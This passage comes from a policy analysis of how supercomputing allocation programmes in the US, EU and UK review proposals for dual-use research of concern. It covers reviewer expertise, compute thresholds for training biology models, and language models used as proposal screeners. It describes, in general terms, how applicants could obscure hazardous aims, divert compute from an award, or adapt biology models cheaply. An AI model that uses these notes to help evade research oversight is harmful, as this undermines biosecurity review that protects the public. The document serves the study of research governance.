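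Self-declaration does make it easier to punish people afterwards. Oak Ridge can monitor everything users do on its systems and open their files without notice. It can disable accounts, withdraw an allocation and take legal action over misuse of its machines. It can also revoke a user's access if they pose "a security, safety, or operational risk". That wording is broad enough to cover a hazardous project, but it comes from the agreement governing user access, not the rules for choosing projects.

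The same policy forbids users to introduce or use malicious software such as viruses and worms, evidently to protect the machines. Read literally, the rule would also stop a security team from running real malware to test a defence, but it might not stop a team from training an AI model to find new flaws in other people's software.

### Export control

Oak Ridge reviews the project description in every application for one security purpose, to identify export-control requirements. OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) sets out this review, and a PI must sign the agreement before the centre will process any accounts. If a project contains controlled technology, the PI has to work with the laboratory's export-control group. The PI must also report any change in scope so that the laboratory can review the project again.

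The export-control review is a better model for a hazard check than anything in the merit review. It covers small discretionary projects as well as INCITE awards, involves people whose job is security, and starts again if the project changes. But its reviewers check whether a project needs an export licence, and most academic work does not. When they find controlled technology, the agreement provides for project-specific steps to comply with the law, but it does not describe a decision on whether anyone should do the research at all.

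INCITE's application form ends with questions about proprietary and sensitive information and about export control, so again the applicant makes the first judgement. Berrill and colleagues tell applicants to keep export-controlled information out of the proposal. INCITE (2024) explains in its policies for the 2026 round that this is because a significant fraction of its reviewers work outside the United States or are foreign nationals. The precaution makes sense, but it may remove the details that would best show an expert what a project could do.

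The NAIRR pilot's first call relied on applicants in the same way. Teams had to identify restrictions on their projects, such as export-controlled code, arms-trade rules or private health data, and explain the security arrangements they needed. They also had to list the citizenship of everyone who needed an account, because some machines were at federal sites.

### Checks on people and rules on publication

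Programmes check applicants' affiliations more strictly than they check what their projects could do. In response to a July 2025 NSF notice, ACCESS stopped accepting people without an institution, required each user's email address to match their employer, and barred anyone associated with organisations or countries on several US government lists. That ban also covers existing users, and ACCESS closes the accounts of those who don't comply.

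The change shows that a programme can add a security condition quickly and enforce it when its funder insists. PIs are also responsible for making sure the people they add to a project are eligible. These checks wouldn't help much with DURC, because a respected virologist at an American university passes all of them, and someone else might misuse the virologist's published results.

Publication rules hinder some dangerous projects and make others worse. ACCESS does not support confidential work, and Oak Ridge's users must make their best efforts to publish. People running a secret weapons programme would find it hard to meet these conditions honestly. But when research is hazardous because of what it reveals, publishing it may cause the harm. The NAIRR pilot's first call required all results to be "open and publishable". If a team discovered halfway through that its model could design a dangerous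 virus, it might have had to choose between breaking that condition and releasing the model.

### Military use of EuroHPC's machines

Applicants to EuroHPC's 2024 call committed not to use their results for military purposes. The commitment appears in the section on dissemination, after a promise to help EuroHPC with publicity. It restricts only the applicants. EuroHPC requires most of its users to share what they learn openly, so an army could use the published results without anyone breaking the commitment.

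EU law used to give a similar priority to civilian work. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which sets the rules for EuroHPC, provided that the use of its supercomputers "shall focus on civilian applications". This did not completely ban military work. The preamble included cybersecurity applications "that may be of dual use". When the EU requested it, EuroHPC's executive director also had to give direct access to cases the EU considered essential for its security and defence.

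The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) replaced the paragraph, and the version in force since 20 January 2026 no longer mentions a focus on civilian applications. The machines are open to public and private users, mainly for publicly funded research, public-sector work and innovation by smaller companies. The exception for security and defence remains.

The Council gave no reason for dropping the phrase. Most of the new regulation concerns AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for building and running AI models. It requires EuroHPC's Governing Board to write specific access rules for gigafactory projects "related to security". Pressure to spend more on defence probably contributed to the change. A European Parliament text (2025) that closely resembles the regulation's preamble named defence among the sectors that need a lot of computing, although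 the Council's final version lists no sectors. In another text, on EU spending programmes, the European Parliament (2025) called for more investment in "cutting-edge dual-use and defence capabilities".

EU law has therefore loosened the condition. A defence project no longer conflicts with the stated focus of EuroHPC's machines, though EuroHPC can still require a pledge of non-military use in its own calls. The change makes little difference for DURC, because a civilian team that computed how a virus could escape antibodies would have satisfied the old rule and could have signed the pledge in good faith.

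### Who can refuse a hazardous project

The fifth premise of the case for review is that someone with the authority to act on a warning does so. Several bodies have that authority: the awards committee and DOE for INCITE, the Governing Board for EuroHPC, UKRI and the ministry for AIRR, and the centres that run the machines for ACCESS.

None of these programs needs a new power to refuse a hazardous project. Besides the panels' rankings, INCITE's committee may weigh "additional considerations". The policy's only example is the wish to include under-represented communities, but the phrase could easily cover public safety. Berrill and colleagues list DOE's approval but don't say on what grounds the department might withhold it. UKRI reserves the right to change its assessment process as needed.

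At ACCESS, one centre's refusal might not stop a project. A centre can decline a request because the project does not meet the machine's eligibility rules, does not match its recommended use or needs software that it cannot run, and the policy does not limit centres to these reasons. But for all but the largest awards, the PI holds credits that they can exchange for time on any of several machines. If one centre refused a project because it thought the work dangerous, the PI could use the credits at another, unless the first centre told the others or ACCESS's own staff stopped the whole project.

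The published rules do not require officials to refuse a dangerous proposal. INCITE's stated grounds for turning down a proposal are that it is incomplete, breaks the guidelines, clearly does not need a machine of this class, or ranks too low. It has refused renewals when a project's scope changed too much or the team made too little progress. The rules give an official who receives a warning about misuse no guidance on how serious a hazard must be to justify refusal, whom to consult or how quickly to decide.

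INCITE could get specialist advice without much trouble. It already sends some proposals to a separate panel on data and AI, and it can invite outside experts to review by mail or telephone, so it could send a virology proposal to a biosecurity specialist. But someone would have to decide to do that, and the members of the awards committee are on it because they manage supercomputers and the science done on them.

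INCITE also sends applicants the panel's written reports along with its decision. If a reviewer explained in detail how someone could misuse the project, the applicants would receive that explanation. It might help them make the work safer, but it would also put hazardous information in an email.

The other problem is that INCITE allows appeals over procedural errors. If the committee rejected a top-ranked project for a reason not in the published criteria, the team could plausibly call that an error. Officials who expect such a complaint have a motive to let a doubtful project through. A refusal is easier to defend if the call has warned applicants that they may lose an award because of a hazard.

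None of the programmes' policies mentions a project being refused as hazardous. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders can't distinguish a programme that has quietly stopped such projects from one that has never noticed any. INCITE publishes its awards but keeps proposals confidential, and ACCESS publishes the titles and abstracts of approved projects but keeps requests and reviewers' comments private. A centre that refused a dangerous project would also have a reason not to announce it, since the announcement could draw attention to the idea.

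## Which projects reach a reviewer, and what their proposals reveal

An official's power to refuse a hazardous project is useful only if someone has read the proposal and the team then does what it proposed. On Frontier and Aurora, outside scientists review the proposals behind roughly nine-tenths of the computing time. Small requests get much less attention. Several programmes grant them after checking eligibility and technical fit, and some hazardous work could easily be done in the time they grant.

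### Reviewed and unreviewed time on Frontier and Aurora

INCITE awards up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, and sends every proposal to a panel. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) awards up to another 30%. For the year from July 2026, that came to about 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, according to the *Call for Proposals* from the Department of Energy (DOE). Outside experts review ALCC proposals too, and specialists at the computing centres assess the technical side. A working group of DOE programme managers and leaders of DOE's computing office then picks the projects, weighing research quality, DOE's mission and national priorities.

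ALCC's managers come from across the Department of Energy (DOE), so an official who funds biology could see a biology proposal before it is awarded computer time. But the programme is partly meant to respond to national emergencies, and a pandemic would bring in proposals about how a virus spreads and mutates just when DOE wanted quick decisions. DOE's *Proposal Submission Information* includes a security questionnaire that covers proprietary information, export control and private data, but not misuse.

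The centres' directors award the last 10% at their discretion. INCITE lists "scientific peer review" as the process for its own awards and ALCC's, but "strategic impact and feasibility" for discretionary ones. On Frontier, that share is about 6 million node-hours a year, enough for seven average INCITE awards.

At Oak Ridge, reviewers of discretionary requests fill in OLCF's *Director's Discretionary (DD) Allocation Review Form* (2024). It covers the state of the code, the scientific merit and the size of the request, but has no question about misuse. The merit section is marked "Answer only if qualified", so a computing specialist can approve the software for a virology project and leave the science blank. The form also has a box for comments that go to the centre's Resource Utilization Council and not to the applicant. A reviewer could use it to describe a hazard without the team seeing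 the description, which INCITE's panel reports do not allow.

Much of the discretionary time goes to teams preparing for the big competitions. INCITE strongly encourages prospective applicants to get discretionary time, because a competitive proposal includes measurements of how the code performs on the machine. Many teams will therefore have run part of their project on Frontier or Aurora before an INCITE panel reads about it. These runs are mostly short tests, but a short test may be enough to complete a hazardous project that needs little computing.

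The nine-tenths is also a share of computing time, and hazard does not grow in proportion to node-hours. For 2015, the Department of Energy's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* lists 56 INCITE awards and 43 from ALCC, but gives no number for the centres' reserves. It does show that smaller awards can be far more numerous. The main programme at NERSC, the department's computing centre in Berkeley, made 634 awards that averaged 3.8 million core-hours (one processor core for one hour), compared with 104 million for INCITE. If INCITE and ALCC made 120 awards in a year and the directors made 200 small ones, scientific panels would cover 90% of the time but only 37.5% of the projects.

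### Quick routes

According to ACCESS's *Project Types*, a panel judges the merit of requests in the third and fourth tiers, Accelerate and Maximize. For the first two, Explore and Discover, the programme confirms only that the applicant is eligible and the machines are suitable. Applicants can get up to 400,000 credits with an abstract for Explore, and up to 1.5 million, half the Accelerate limit, with a one-page request for Discover. ACCESS usually decides within two weeks. A PI with several grants can hold a separate project for each.

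Some ACCESS requests don't describe any particular research. University staff who help colleagues use supercomputers can get an allocation for those colleagues to try the machines. Other requests come from teams that run "science gateways", typically websites through which many people submit calculations to a shared allocation. A gateway request describes the software and its expected users, but the calculations come later and may be submitted by people who hadn't heard of the gateway when the request was reviewed.

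EuroHPC's Benchmark mode lets teams test software before they apply for more time. EuroHPC JU (2025) grants these requests in order of arrival, within a monthly quota. Development Access gives teams longer to write and improve code, and EuroHPC JU (2025) promises access within two to three weeks. Two newer modes serve companies that work on AI. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) requires an eligibility check and a technical assessment, with "no competitive selection process". EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to ten times as much time as Playground Access to start-ups and small companies that already know how to use a supercomputer.

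The UK's Gateway route is a little more demanding. One member of staff considers whether the project uses AI in a new way, has clear outputs, and supports government policy. UKRI welcomes projects in the life sciences and defence, among other sectors. The ethics criterion for the large awards is not among the Gateway criteria.

| Route | Most time per award | Check before the award | Usual wait |
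|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | 400,000 credits | Eligibility and suitability, from an abstract | Two weeks |
| ACCESS Discover | 1.5 million credits | Eligibility and suitability, from one page | Two weeks |
| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | Light review by one member of staff | One month |
| EuroHPC Benchmark | 2,500 node-hours | Technical feasibility | Two to three weeks |
| EuroHPC Development | 4,500 node-hours | Technical feasibility | Two to three weeks |
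| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | Eligibility and technical feasibility | Two working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU-hours | Technical feasibility | Four working days |

Even large requests don't always go to scientists for review. Companies can ask EuroHPC for up to 2.4 million GPU-hours through its Large Scale mode. The National Competence Centre in HPC describes the evaluators as an "industry innovation group" that judges innovation and impact within two weeks.

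### What a GPU-hour can train

How much the quick routes matter depends on what a team can do with the time. An Isambard-AI chip running at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours therefore provides about 1.4 × 10²² operations, compared with 2 × 10²⁴ for the largest award in the *AI open access call*.

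Training some recent biology models took well over 10²³ operations, the threshold at which the revoked US order of 2023 required reports. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per letter, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations for Evo 2. The company EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.1 × 10²⁴ for its protein model ESM3, which it described in *Science* in January 2025.

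| Award or model | Training operations | Multiple of the 10²³ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GenSLMs (2022) | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 0.016 |
| AIRR Gateway, 10,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.14 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, 50,000 GPU-hours on similar chips | 7.2 × 10²² | 0.72 |
| ESM3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| AIRR open call, 1.4 million GPU-hours | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20 |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 |

The UK's division between quick and full review is in about the right place for the training of large models. Reaching the threshold takes about 70,000 GPU-hours, seven times a Gateway award. A team that wanted to train a model the size of Evo 2 would need slightly more than the largest award in the open call, and other applicants would read its plan. UKRI lets a researcher make any number of Gateway applications, and it can add 50% to an award that is nearly used up. But each application must stand alone, the team must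 use the time within three months, and newcomers have priority, so Gateway awards would be an awkward way to train one large model.

EuroHPC's cutoff leaves less margin. A Fast Lane team would cross the threshold if it got 56% of the chips' peak speed instead of 40%, which is difficult but plausible, or if it trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on these chips. Many EuroHPC machines have older chips with about a third of the speed, and the same award would fall far short of the threshold on those.

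All this applies to training a model from scratch. A Gateway award already provides about nine times the compute that the GenSLMs team used for its models of viral genomes. Adapting an existing model takes far less. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on another billion letters of DNA takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or some 170 GPU-hours, which is less than 2% of a Gateway award. The choice of sequences would matter much more than the size of the request. Urbina and colleagues' drug-discovery model took less than six hours on a company server to produce its list of toxic molecules. Researchers can do work on that scale on a university's own machines, without answering a call for proposals.

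### What an INCITE proposal contains

A team applying to INCITE must submit a narrative of up to 15 pages that explains what advance it expects and compares its work with its competitors'. The narrative sets out the team's goals, theory and methods in enough detail for someone to measure progress every year. The team must also provide the number and size of the planned runs, the milestone each run serves, the software, the data, and measurements of the actual code running on a problem related to the research.

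These requirements are meant to show that a team is ready to use the machine, but they also help reveal hazards. Researchers who want to compute how a virus could escape human antibodies would struggle to write six pages on their objectives without naming the virus, the protein and the kind of mutations they will try. They would also have to explain why the answer matters. A virologist on the panel would then have most of the information needed to recognize the danger.

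Applicants need not mention other hazards. INCITE does not require them to list the sequences or molecules that go into a calculation, or to say who will use the results and whether anyone plans to make the designs in a laboratory. Berrill and colleagues advise applicants to describe the long-term use of their data, for example whether it will be public, so a reviewer may learn that a team intends to release its model. But the technical part concerns volume, and a team can satisfy it by stating that the training data occupies 40 terabytes and that the model runs efficiently on 2,000 nodes.

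Reviewers also can't tell much from the software a project uses. Chemists use the same molecular dynamics program, which computes how atoms move, to study how both medicines and toxins bind to proteins. The performance graphs in proposals for the two kinds of study could look identical. Even a candid team can't yet list a general-purpose AI model's abilities in its proposal.

An ACCESS abstract has room for almost none of this. The sentence "We will test how a protein language model scales across several GPUs" could accurately describe either a harmless student project or the first step in designing a toxin.

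### What applicants know and choose to write

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate by definition, so most of the people who propose it are presumably honest and have no reason to hide anything, and many will not have noticed the hazard. If the danger lies in the stated aim, it will usually appear in a detailed proposal, but if it lies in a by-product, it may not. For example, a team might design harmless viral shells that carry gene therapy past a patient's immune system, and write 15 good pages about patients, doses and delivery without thinking to discuss whether the same method would help a dangerous virus evade the immune system. A reviewer would have to think of that question.

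Another applicant has seen the hazard and would rather not draw attention to it. The proposal can obscure it without saying anything false, by describing "immune escape" as "adaptation of surface proteins under selective pressure" and the virus as "a model system". At INCITE this hurts a proposal's chances, because fewer than half of new proposals succeed and potential impact counts most. A team can hardly claim that its work will lead to a better vaccine without saying which disease the vaccine is for. On the quick routes, vagueness does not hurt an application. ALCC applicants can also name people and institutions they do not want as reviewers. Scientists usually do this to avoid rivals, but it would also exclude a colleague who had objected to similar work.

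Reviewers have little hope of detecting from a proposal that an applicant intends to run a different project. INCITE makes this deception laborious because the team needs working code, performance data and a credible record in the field. But a team could use a real project as cover. One per cent of an average award on Frontier is 8,270 node-hours, and each node has four GPUs, so the team could divert about 33,000 GPU-hours and still finish everything it promised. The main protection for the public programmes is that such applicants have better options, since commercial cloud companies rent out GPUs without asking for a scientific proposal.

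### Drift after the award

Honest teams also end up running work that nobody reviewed, because research changes direction. Proposals for INCITE's 2027 round were due on 15 June 2026, for awards that begin on 1 February 2027. A three-year project from that round would still be running in January 2030, under a plan its team wrote three and a half years earlier.

INCITE's yearly renewal is the best check on this in any of the programmes. Under its *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, a team must explain any change in its research objectives, computational approach or personnel. It also reports the share of its hours it has used, its job sizes and number of users, labels additional milestones "New", and provides performance data for any major code that was not in the original proposal. It should discuss significant changes with the programme manager before applying.

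The reviewers then decide whether the project is still the one that INCITE chose, but this check can miss a change that is very important for safety. Suppose the antibody team switches from a mild virus to a lethal one. The objective, the code and the people stay the same, and the switch might appear as one new line in the milestone table. Teams also write renewals only between the years of a multiyear award, so a team with a one-year award never writes one, and neither does any team in its last year.

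Reports cover some of the remaining time. If a team's final report on an ALCC project is more than 15 days late, Argonne's ALCF blocks the team's new ALCC project and disables its jobs. The centre can evidently stop a project quickly when it has a clear rule to enforce, but this rule concerns lateness. The small awards described in ALCF's *Director’s Discretionary Allocation Program* usually last three to six months, and teams file no quarterly or final reports for them.

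ACCESS gives teams in its three smaller tiers half their credits at the start and the rest after a progress report of up to three pages. The report is a good opportunity to notice that a project has departed from its plan, even for Explore projects that began with only an abstract. Every team must also send a final report that briefly describes significant deviations from the plan, but by then the computing is over. EuroHPC's users likewise report to EuroHPC JU after their allocation ends.

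A project can also drift from its proposal when new people join. An INCITE proposal names those responsible for significant parts of the research, and the PI approves other accounts later. In a large collaboration, the PI may also divide the award among several teams. ACCESS expects PIs to know what their collaborators do. The programmes' checks on added users cover their identity and employer. A renewal might show that a project had grown from 12 users to 60 without showing what the 48 new ones were running. The centre's own records typically list each job's program, number of nodes and running time. These give little information about the research when the program is general-purpose. A new postdoctoral researcher can therefore start work that no reviewer has read about, and the PI may be the only person able to notice.

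## Whether reviewers can recognise a hazardous project

Even when a proposal describes the dangerous part of the work, someone on the scientific panel has to recognise the danger. A computational chemist may not know that a certain viral protein suppresses the immune system, and so may miss a sentence that would alarm a virologist. A reviewer who does know what the protein does may still never think about misuse, because the review form covers milestones and node-hours. Only a reviewer with the relevant knowledge can fix the first problem, but asking reviewers about misuse may be enough to fix the second.

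Most of the evidence on whether reviewers can recognise a hazardous project comes from laboratory biology, so applying it to supercomputing panels requires some care.

### Who reads the proposals

Berrill and colleagues describe INCITE's reviewers as "computational-science-savvy senior scientists and engineers" from national laboratories, universities and industry. The 109 who served in the 2026 round included fellows of scientific societies, members of national academies and heads of university departments. Many reviewers serve year after year. INCITE's example biology projects concern protein structure and folding, enzymes, membrane channels and biofuels, which suggests a panel of structural biologists and biophysicists. Such a panel might include someone who has worked with dangerous viruses, but INCITE does not say that it looks for such experience. Applicants can also suggest reviewers,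 and they will naturally suggest people who do similar work.

Members of ACCESS's review committee mainly judge how well a team will use the machines, so they need to know about algorithms and hardware. If a member suspected a hazard, ACCESS's confidentiality rules would make it hard to get a second opinion. Only the committee, the project's leaders, NSF, and the staff of ACCESS and the computing centres may see a request, unless the PI agrees to share it more widely. A member who wanted to show a proposal to an outside biosecurity specialist would therefore need permission from the PI whose work had caused the concern.

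Two experts scored each proposal in EuroHPC's 2024 AI call. Between them they could cover the machine learning and the application, but if the application was drug design, neither was likely to know much about chemical weapons.

Applicants for the UK's large AIRR awards review each other's proposals, and the government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) warns them that they may receive proposals from outside their discipline. A researcher who trains weather models could be asked to score a protein-design project. The guidance also tells reviewers to record anything unclear as a weakness rather than ask about it, since applicants cannot reply. This rule is reasonable for scoring, but it stops a reviewer who is unsure whether a project is hazardous from asking the applicant, when one question would often resolve the doubt.

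### What a specialist would look for

According to *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026), a reader judging whether an experiment would make a microbe more dangerous must understand how that microbe causes disease, what the altered genes do and how the experiment works, and then predict how the changed microbe would behave in a living host. Some genes matter much more than others. Godbold and colleagues call proteins that only help a bacterium stick to human cells the "floor" of pathogenic function, and they found no case where adding such a protein alone made a harmless microbe harmful. They suspect that proteins that suppress the immune system's early signals make the most difference.

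A biophysicist would simulate all these proteins in much the same way, by computing an energy for a molecule and its binding partner, so a proposal to study any of them would look equally sound. A biosecurity specialist would first ask what the protein does in an infection, and then whether anyone planned to put the computed design into a living microbe.

A chemical weapons specialist reading a drug-discovery proposal would ask what the software does with its toxicity predictions. Urbina and colleagues generated their toxic molecules largely by making their model reward predicted toxicity, which it normally penalises. A security researcher would ask whether a tool for finding software flaws produces a report or a working attack, whether people still use the affected software, and whether its makers will hear about the flaws first.

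When a project will train an AI model on biological data, the specialist has to consider what the finished model could do, as well as the organism in the training set. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem in terms of such capabilities. INCITE's separate data and AI panel could probably judge whether the training will work, but its members would need a biologist's help to identify which of the resulting capabilities are dangerous.

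### Why merit reviewers might do well anyway

The scientists on these panels are arguably better placed than any security specialist to recognise a hazardous project, because they understand the method, and a hazard usually depends on whether the method works. A specialist may take an alarming sentence in a proposal at face value, while a reviewer who has spent years on the same kind of simulation knows that its error bars are too wide to guide an experiment.

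Reviewers also know what is new. Refusing computer time for a calculation that a dozen groups have already published protects nobody. But when a proposal would remove the one obstacle that has kept a dangerous idea impractical, the people most likely to notice are those who have been stuck on that obstacle themselves.

Reviewers also read the proposal before the work starts, when it is still easy to change. A panel can suggest using a milder virus or planning to withhold some results. Once the results exist, the choices are much worse, as the most famous case in this field shows.

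### The influenza studies of 2012

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both groups had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do.

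NIH had funded both groups, so the work had passed through US grant review. The public controversy began only when the papers were written. *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research* recounts that the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for guidance on publication. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, it supported publication, and both papers appeared in full that spring and early summer.

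By then there were few other options. Under a 1985 US directive, the results of fundamental research are either open or classified. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, classifying the flu papers was impractical because the groups had done the work in an unclassified setting, and they could be redacted only if the government invoked export controls. Editors have almost always published such papers in full. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists similar outcomes for the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, later studies of H7N9 flu and the synthesis of horsepox virus.

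NIH's reviewers very likely knew enough to see the problem. The research aimed to increase transmissibility, which the Fink committee had put on its list of worrying experiments in 2004. NIH asked reviewers about biohazards to laboratory staff and the environment, which covers accidents, but misuse was not a standard part of scoring. The reviewers most likely didn't flag the problem because NIH didn't ask them about misuse. However, NIH keeps its panels' discussions confidential, so it cannot be ruled out that some reviewers considered misuse and decided that the research was worth the risk. The advisory board eventually reached a similar conclusion about publishing it.

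If a project's stated aim is dangerous, a virologist who is asked to review it will probably notice. But the flu applications went to a funder that specialises in biomedicine, and even there nobody stopped the work or drew public attention to it. A computing panel with one virologist, or none, has less expertise to draw on.

### How often journals flag manuscripts

Journals give some idea of how often scientific readers raise a concern without much prompting. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that about twelve of those (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and about nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years.

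The 5.8% is a share of journals, not of manuscripts. A journal that flagged one paper in five years counts the same as one that flagged fifty, and many of the journals in a random sample would rarely receive a paper about a pathogen. More than 60% of the editors did not reply, and those who did may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't. The survey also can't show whether a field has few hazardous papers or many that nobody noticed.

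The written answers show more clearly than the percentages that some editors of life-science journals did not know to check whether a manuscript was dual-use. One editor had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use without ever having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two different methods of peer review.

Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, also cites many empirical surveys that found relatively few practising scientists aware of the destructive potential of their work. He argues that recognition depends on how much attention a subject is getting. His example is a 2001 paper from Australia, in which researchers trying to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus far more lethal. The paper caused an outcry, and he compares how people regarded such research before and after periods of prominent attention.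 More recently, *Dual-Use Quickscan*, which presents a web tool for researchers to check their own projects, still describes awareness among life scientists as needing "continuous attention".

All of this concerns life scientists, whom American policies have addressed since 2012. No such policies have addressed the fluid dynamicists or machine-learning engineers on a computing panel, and they probably know no more about the subject than biologists do.

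### How far experts agree

Specialists disagree with one another, which makes adding one to the panel less helpful. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students to assess one or more of four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. For each project, participants read four to eight pages, worked through questions adapted from the US government's guide, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5.

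For two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. When asked which of eight safety measures a project needed, two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60% of them. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 measures, and two people picking at random at that rate would agree on about 58%. Agreement was higher (81%) on the two drastic measures, modifying the project or stopping it, mainly because hardly any experts wanted either.

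One project engineered a cockroach-killing fungus to evade the insects' immune defences. The experts gave it the lowest average risk score of the four projects, 1.6 out of 5. iGEM regards the project as a near miss and tightened its rules on gain-of-function work afterwards. There is no agreed right answer, so the experts cannot be said to be wrong, but a programme that consulted them would have treated the team quite differently from one that consulted iGEM.

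These figures probably exaggerate how much experts would disagree in ordinary practice, because Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects, and the experts worked alone and could not ask the teams for more information. Only 8 to 11 experts rated each project. But borderline projects are the ones for which a programme would need an expert, and AIRR's reviewers cannot ask questions either.

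Panel size matters when opinions are this divided. Two of the eight experts who considered one project, which used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, would have stopped it. Greene and colleagues calculate a 24% chance that a committee of five drawn from such experts would include nobody who would stop the project. The chance is 42% with the three reviewers that INCITE assigns to a proposal, and 56% with EuroHPC's two. Both of these figures assume that the reviewers have the same training as Greene's experts. INCITE's panels do meet to discuss the proposals, so other members can object if they have read the proposal closely enough.

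The students' answers are good news for merit review. On a five-point scale, they rated their familiarity with dual-use research of concern at 2.28, against 4.29 for the experts. Yet people who knew some biology and very little about biosecurity could see a possible hazard once someone had given them a definition and asked about it. The students judged the projects to be somewhat riskier than the experts did (2.93 against 2.32), so a panel of non-specialists would need someone to sort the projects it flagged, but their ratings varied no more widely than the experts' did. Working through the government's questions made no measurable difference to the students' average rating, which suggests that asking reviewers about risk matters more than the number of questions on the form.

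Godbold and colleagues found somewhat more agreement among specialists. Three scientists, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology, judged whether 22 papers in which researchers had altered viruses or their genes were dangerous gain-of-function research. They agreed on 15 and split on seven. But the second and third scientists saw the first one's written verdict before giving their own, which probably made them agree more often. The published table also lists one study twice, once as unanimous and once as split, so the counts may be slightly off.

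One of the disputed papers shows why proposals are harder to judge than papers. Researchers had replaced an immune-suppressing protein in the smallpox vaccine virus with its monkeypox counterpart, and the new virus did not suppress the immune system. The first evaluator counted the work as dangerous because the researchers seemed to have expected the virus to do so. The other two evaluators disagreed. Someone reading the proposal could have judged the work only by what the researchers expected, because there was no result yet.

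Scientists also disagree about merit. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a replica of NIH's process. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different ones. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so they varied little in quality, and reviewers would have recognised a clearly bad application. Reviewers may likewise agree that a plan to make smallpox resist vaccines is hazardous but disagree about the hazards of most projects they actually receive.

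Such a disagreement arose at NIH in 2025. After President Trump's order on dangerous gain-of-function research, the agency's leaders asked staff at its infectious-disease institute to identify projects that might qualify. The staff drew up a list, then cut it to the projects they judged to meet the definition. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's statement that this was inappropriate and that the principal deputy director had ordered the staff to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. In a letter, the deputy director flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions included "research long recognized as essential to public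 health".

The same tuberculosis experiment can look reckless or prudent. Researchers often move a gene from the tuberculosis bacterium into a harmless relative that grows much faster and needs less containment. Godbold and colleagues point out that the relative may gain a harmful function, which can meet the criteria for dangerous research, though one reason for the method is to avoid handling the tuberculosis bacterium itself. An official working from a list of criteria would flag the project, but a microbiologist would want to know which gene was moved.

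### Language models as a screen

A programme that lacks specialists could try using a language model to flag proposals for closer review. Researchers tested several related uses in 2026, though not this exact one.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closest, in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They took about 52,700 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025 and kept the 2,361 whose titles or abstracts contained words from official lists of pathogens, techniques and policy terms. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these, three times each, on 17 criteria. It flagged 232, including 114 on the criteria for dual-use research of concern (DURC). If the rest of the 2,361 were similar, about 270 preprints, or one in 200 of the original 52,700, would be flagged as possible DURC.

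Nobody knows how many of those flags were right, because Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check them on any large scale. One flagged preprint studied how bat coronaviruses spill over to other species, which is a normal public-health question. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent. On the usual measure of agreement between repeated scorings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.8, depending on the criterion. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same kind of preprints an average score about one-sixth as high, so a programme that switched models would in effect change its definition of a hazard.

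As a control, the team scored 500 random preprints from a server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and the average was almost zero. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but the criteria all concern biology, so a method for breaking into hospital networks would presumably also have scored close to zero.

The only test on real funding proposals concerned relevance rather than hazard. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) used a language model and a list of keywords to pick out proposals that fitted an Indian government call, and compared the results with a committee's choices among 959 proposals.

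| Method | Found, of the 323 the committee kept | Wrongly included, of the 636 it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 255 (79%) | 115 (18%) |
| Language model | 148 (46%) | 96 (15%) |

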